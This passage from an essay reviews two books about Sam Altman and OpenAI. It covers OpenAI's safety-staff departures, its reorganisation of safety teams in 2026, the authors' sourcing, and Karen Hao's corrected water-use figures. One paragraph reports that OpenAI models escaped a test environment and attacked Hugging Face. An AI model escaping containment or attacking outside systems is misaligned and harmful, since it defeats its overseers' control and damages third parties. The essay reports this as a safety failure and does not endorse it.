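Amodei and several senior colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. People at OpenAI call the departure "the divorce". According to The Economist, Altman had alienated some of the researchers who cared most about safety. The episode fits a pattern in Hagey's biography, in which Altman keeps losing people because they stop trusting him. Amodei took a similar view, writing in private notes quoted by Tech Brew that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

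Hao accepts that the two sides genuinely disagreed about safety, especially about OpenAI's plans to sell access to its language model GPT-3, but she does not think the dispute produced a different kind of company. According to Tom Johnson's review on I'd Rather Be Writing, she believes Anthropic also lets the end justify the means. Johnson replies that competition leaves Anthropic few alternatives, which is closer to Hagey's explanation than to Hao's. Anthropic may well handle safety differently, but it builds the same kind of model and needs the same data and computing power, so the split changed little about what Hao objects to most.

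The departures of 2024 are harder for her. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to stop AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. The team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to the New Yorker investigation. Its leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team. Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on readiness for AGI, left that October. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated his exit as part of a series.

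Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit in April. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. If belief in AGI binds people to the company, it is odd that some of the strongest believers left and criticised it in public. Hao could answer that the belief still feeds the industry, because Sutskever, for one, left to found Safe Superintelligence. This does not explain Kokotajlo or Brundage, who did not join rivals. However, Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks, which is good evidence for Hao's claim that the companies filter what the public learns.

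Kokotajlo is also central to the dispute over the exit agreements. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose their shares. Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up most of his family's wealth rather than sign. Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares. According to Transformer, Hagey gives Altman the last word on this, while Hao presents the episode as one more case of him lying.

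A former researcher supported Hao's version in court papers filed a month before her book came out. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that Todor Markov accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he had known. Markov concluded that OpenAI's charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealists without restraining the company, which is very close to Hao's thesis. Markov now works at Anthropic, but much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his claims about Altman and insisted that its mission would stay the same.

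Hagey's general explanation does not work well here, because OpenAI's need for a great deal of money for computers did not require it to keep its former staff quiet for life.

### Objections to the empire argument

Other reviewers share The Economist's view that the colonial comparison is excessive. Transformer finds some of Hao's comparisons distasteful, especially one between the AI boom and the cotton gin, which intensified slavery, and worries that they trivialise slavery and colonialism. Johnson points out that the British East India Company is the only imperial power she compares with OpenAI in any detail. OpenAI has no army and has to obey the laws of the countries it works in.

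These objections apply more to the word "empire" than to what Hao found. Deck, who defends her, finds her case "compellingly argued" and thinks it is strongest where she reports from particular places, though he regrets how often it gives way to boardroom drama. Johnson worries that the few heartbreaking lives in those reports may not be typical. The doubt is fair, and it matters more because the book also contains a serious error about a data centre's water use.

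In 2026 Hao restated her case in a way that hardly depends on comparing OpenAI to a colonial power. She told Cadwalladr that the problem is that a few executives make decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold them accountable, and that people who ask whether Altman is a good or a bad person are missing this.

But Hao has not given up the empire metaphor. She argues that empires depend on the resources they take, so people can weaken them by refusing to provide them. She says that protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025. She also credits grassroots action with the end of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She attributes OpenAI's shortage of computing power, its investors' nervousness and Sora's low usage to resistance. This is a stretch, because losing interest in an app is not resistance. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the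 team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

Transformer's more serious complaint is about how Hao treats AGI. She argues that the idea is absurd because nobody can cleanly define intelligence. But OpenAI defines AGI by the work it could do, and a system that met that definition would transform the economy however intelligence is defined. Hao relies on this definition herself when she says that OpenAI is openly trying to automate jobs away. Transformer adds that she dismisses catastrophic risk as a speculative distraction, and so never weighs it.

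Near the end of the book, Hao writes that she does not dismiss AI entirely. She rejects the idea that its benefits require people to surrender their privacy, their agency and the value of their work. This answers anyone who thinks she opposes the technology, but it does not answer Transformer's criticism, since the doomers could be right about the danger even if she is right about the companies.

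Hao's doubts about AGI became harder to sustain in May 2026, when The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. But the research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. Neither result settles Hao's claims about labour and power.

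### OpenAI's safety teams and priorities in 2026

OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gave its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The previous version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Gioino reports an argument by Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, that it would be hard to hold boards accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. It had already used that wording in public for years, so the removal of "safely" may be less significant than it seems. The filing also dropped a promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That change is more revealing, because OpenAI could no longer plausibly make the promise.

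Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

More of the company's safety teams have since closed or moved. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the seven people whose job was to promote the mission had gone to other teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told WIRED that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

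In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. According to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That could be an improvement, since the people assessing a risk work alongside the engineers who can reduce it, but it could also leave nobody looking at the risks as a whole.

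The timing looked bad because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The public then had nothing reassuring to weigh against that serious failure. But in early August OpenAI also slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the company's own "critical" threshold, which showed that someone there could still put safety ahead of a launch.

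David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wants AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plant operators do, with layers of backup.

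Robinson also wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next. His account is much closer to Hagey's picture of decent people under pressure than to Hao's. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed its safety tests.

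On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin independent assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That scope includes Robinson's worry about carelessness, but not Hao's question of who decides what OpenAI builds, and at whose expense.

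## Disputes over access, sources and errors

OpenAI cooperated with Hagey but not with Hao. Shortly before their books came out, Altman endorsed two books about himself and the company in a post on X, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He also complained about people "intent on twisting things". In a post pinned to her Bluesky page, Hao told readers that Altman "isn't keen on you reading my book". She said she had sought OpenAI's perspective throughout her reporting, and that the company told her for months that it would provide it but never did.

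### What access gave each author

In 2019 Hao spent three days inside OpenAI for the first journalist's profile of the company, which MIT Technology Review published in 2020. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she recalls that the company preached openness and collaboration but was secretive and competitive. After the profile appeared, OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years. But when she began *Empire of AI*, she found that many current and former employees wanted to talk to her because they had liked the profile.

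This gave Hao good sources but probably also a skewed set, because people who trust a reporter over a critical article are likely to be more critical than their colleagues. Hagey's sources may have leaned the other way. According to the description of her book at Linden Tree Books, she spent hours with Altman and interviewed his family, friends, teachers, mentors and investors. Many of those people are fond of him or have made money with him.

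The Economist says *The Optimist* could be called "the authorised version" and that Hao's lack of access gave her account "more bite". "Authorised" is a little misleading, since a subject with control over the text would probably have cut the revolts at Loopt and the accusation that he invented McCauley's opinion. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who reviewed both books for The New York Times, noted Altman's cooperation but called Hagey's book "critical, but no hagiography", in a review that W. W. Norton quotes.

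Altman may have had tactical reasons for cooperating with a biographer. *Michael Lewis reveals he's got a deal to write a Sam Altman book* (Lichtenberg, 2026) relays a story from Lewis, who wrote *The Big Short*, about a dinner with Altman a few years earlier. Altman said that several people wanted to write his biography and that he did not really want one, but he thought choosing one author might make the others leave him alone. Lewis did not say whether Hagey was among them. The story depends on Lewis's memory, and if Altman did use this tactic, it did not deter Hao.

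Access let Hagey collect memories that only Altman and his family could supply, and it let Altman answer his critics. But a reporter who has spent hours with a charming man may become reluctant to contradict him. Hagey accepted Altman's explanation of the exit agreements too readily, which suggests that this happened at least once. Hao, by contrast, got no answers from OpenAI, so she could not test her sources' stories against the company's best defence, and her readers cannot tell which innocent explanations she missed. OpenAI is largely to blame for that, because it had months to respond.

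Hao is suspicious of reporting that depends on access to companies. She told The Nerve that AI companies exploit the weakness of journalism as a business, because many publications need scoops to attract readers and subscribers. Her worry is fair for daily news, where a reporter who annoys a company may lose the next story. It applies less to Hagey, who got her interviews and still published much of the most damaging material about Altman.

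Both books also cover Altman's estrangement from his younger sister, Annie. She sued him in January 2025, alleging that he sexually abused her when they were children. Altman, their mother and their brothers deny the allegation.

### Interviews and shared sources

The published interview counts for each book vary but are compatible. For *The Optimist*, Norton's British page gives more than 200 interviews, and Linden Tree Books' description gives more than 250. For *Empire of AI*, C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", along with a large collection of correspondence and documents. The counts for Hao's book vary mostly because some accounts count people and others count interviews.

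These totals are a poor measure of how well either author documented the firing. An interview with one of Altman's schoolteachers counts as much as one with a director who voted to remove him, and only a small group of people knew what had happened between Altman, his executives and the board. Both authors relied on unnamed sources for some of their most important claims. Former employees had good reason to ask for anonymity, given OpenAI's exit agreements. But readers in May 2025 could not judge those sources, and could check parts of their accounts only after later testimony under oath.

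According to Wu's review, Hagey and Hao drew mostly on the same sources. Transformer and others treat the agreement between the books as a reason to believe them, but agreement is weaker evidence when the sources are shared. If two witnesses each have a one in five chance of being wrong about a meeting, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 25. If both reporters interviewed the same witness, the chance of error is still one in five.

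The agreement between the books still shows that the witness told both reporters a consistent story, and it makes it unlikely that either reporter misheard or embellished it. The agreement is more impressive because Hagey had access to Altman's side and did not find a reason to reject the accounts Hao had heard. The overlap is good evidence that the books accurately report what people at OpenAI were saying about Altman, but weaker evidence that those people were right.

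### The water error

The most serious known error in either book is in Hao's chapter on AI's environmental costs. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's population. MOSACAT, a local activist group, had found in Google's 347-page filing that the company planned to use an estimated 169 litres of drinking water a second.

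In her endnote, Hao calculated that the data centre would use 5,329,584,000 litres a year at 169 litres a second. She divided this by residents' use in 2019, listed as 5,097,946 litres in a document from the local water agency, to get 1,045.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that the agency's number was impossible. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he divided it by the population and the number of days in a year and got about 0.2 litres per person per day. An adult needs to drink at least ten times that to stay alive, and the average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day from the municipal supply. Masley guessed that the figure was actually in cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

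He was right. Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, explaining that the government document had labelled its figures as litres when they were in cubic metres. Residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, or about 159 litres each per day, and the data centre could use 1.045 times as much. Her new sentence says the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

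Hao had four fact-checkers, whom she thanks in the book, and she had doubted the number herself. She told Masley in a reply that it "initially seemed strange". A Chilean journalist working with her therefore asked the agency whether it had mixed up its units, but the agency never answered. Hao and the journalist then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute. These sources corroborated the number, and Hao used it.

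This resembles the problem with the books' shared sources. People who had followed the same dispute may have taken the figure from the same document, or from one another. If so, their agreement added very little evidence that it was correct. Dividing the figure by 88,000 people would have been a better check than asking any of them.

### What Hao changed and what she kept

Masley says that Hao was off by a factor of about 4,500. The unit error accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the rest depends on how much water the data centre would have used. The 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw. Companies usually ask for enough to cover the hottest days with every server running, and Masley points out that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used only about a fifth of a similar allowance. He estimates that the Chilean project would have raised demand by about 3% on a water system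 serving some 650,000 people. One site in Oregon is weak evidence for such a precise figure, but he is surely right that a permit is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Hao kept the maximum in her corrected sentence. She argues that "could use" is accurate and that any discount to the figure for an unbuilt data centre would be speculation, because scientists have not agreed on how large it should be. She adds that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, when it sought a 48% increase for three existing data centres.

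These are reasonable grounds for reporting the maximum, but not for leaving out the word "maximum". A reader who does not know that 169 litres is the maximum will mistake an extreme case for a likely one. On the corrected figures, the data centre would use more water than the residents of Cerrillos only if it drew about 96% of that maximum, averaged over the year.

Hao's other correction concerns a global forecast. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, projected that AI would withdraw 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of water in 2027, but Hao had written that AI could "consume" that much. Withdrawal includes all the water taken from a river or aquifer, even if it is later returned, while consumption includes only the water that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Power stations withdraw a lot of water for cooling and return most of it. The researchers' estimate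 for consumption was about a tenth as large, and Masley calculates that only around 3% of Hao's total would be drinking water used in data centres. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and made clear that the total includes water for generating electricity.

Masley also objected to passages that Hao did not change. One passage describes Google's plan to take two million gallons a day from Uruguay's drinking water supply during a severe drought. Hao compares this with the daily use of 55,000 people but does not mention that the capital's system supplies about 132 million gallons a day, of which Google would have taken about 1.5%. She told Masley that most of his criticisms reflected philosophical differences. On 18 December, Masley still praised her for engaging directly and fixing the two main problems, and said the chapter now left readers better informed.

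The corrected figure for Cerrillos is still large. Molly Taft of WIRED wrote that a single facility's request for more water than a town's residents use is "nothing to sneeze at", particularly in a country nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google dropped the project in 2024 after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that AI's water use is not a nationwide crisis in America but will be a big problem in places that are already short of water. This assessment supports both Hao's decision to report from places in drought and Masley's complaint that she gave readers a poor sense of scale.

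### What the error means for the rest of the book

The error in Hao's water figure, which came from a muddled unit in a Chilean document, is not a good reason to dismiss her account of Altman's firing, including what he told his directors. That account rests on different sources, Hagey's reporting broadly matches it, and former executives and directors have since confirmed important parts of it under oath.

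Hao's arithmetic is less worrying than her decision to print a number she suspected was wrong without warning readers. She had tried and failed to get an answer from the only body that could settle the question. If she treated a source's uncertain memory of a private conversation the same way, outsiders could not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. Both of her corrections also reduced the harm she had attributed to AI. Two cases cannot prove a bias, but they are a reason to check the numbers behind her empire argument before repeating them.

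Other people had been repeating the mistaken thousandfold comparison for months. According to Masley, Hao gave it in an interview with Tech Policy Press, and the book had about 1,000 reviews on Amazon before he noticed the mistake. Such errors matter more because Hao influences other reporters. A Pulitzer Center programme she helped create has trained thousands of journalists to cover AI, according to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*.

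No comparable error in *The Optimist* has come to light. The closest challenges are Graham's insistence that nobody fired Altman from Y Combinator and Sutskever's small correction about how he had expected the staff to react. This is to Hagey's credit, but her book is also harder for outsiders to check because it relies mostly on private conversations. Hao printed her sources and arithmetic in an endnote, where a sceptical reader could find the mistake.

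### Awards and reviews

Hao has won more prizes than Hagey. Her website lists the National Book Critics Circle Award, the Los Angeles Times Book Award, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, the Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. She won the critics' prize in March 2026, three months after her correction, so the error did not ruin the book's standing. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker called her reporting inside OpenAI "exceptional" and was persuaded by her argument that the public should worry more about labour and the environment than about whether AI is sentient.

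*The Optimist* was also well reviewed. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, the Financial Times put it among the best summer books, and Amazon ranked it among the top 20 biographies and the top 20 business books of 2025. The praise on the two books' web pages doesn't reliably show which one critics preferred, because several critics reviewed both books together and both pages quote Wu's "excellent and deeply reported", the Financial Times' "timely and myth-busting" and The Economist's "deeply researched, gripping".

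Transformer, which preferred Hagey's book, found Hao's reporting "exemplary" but thought that polemics and a lack of focus often undermined it. It also considered her economics one-sided. Hao draws on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions tend to make people without power worse off, and Acemoglu endorsed her book. Transformer replies that technology has, over time, improved life expectancy, child mortality and living standards across society. Both claims can be true, because a technology can make one generation of workers poorer and still benefit their grandchildren.

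Transformer's preference makes sense for anyone who mainly wants to understand Altman. Yet it thought Hao was at her best on the content moderators in Kenya, some of whom suffered psychological trauma, and a chief executive's biography would not usually cover them.
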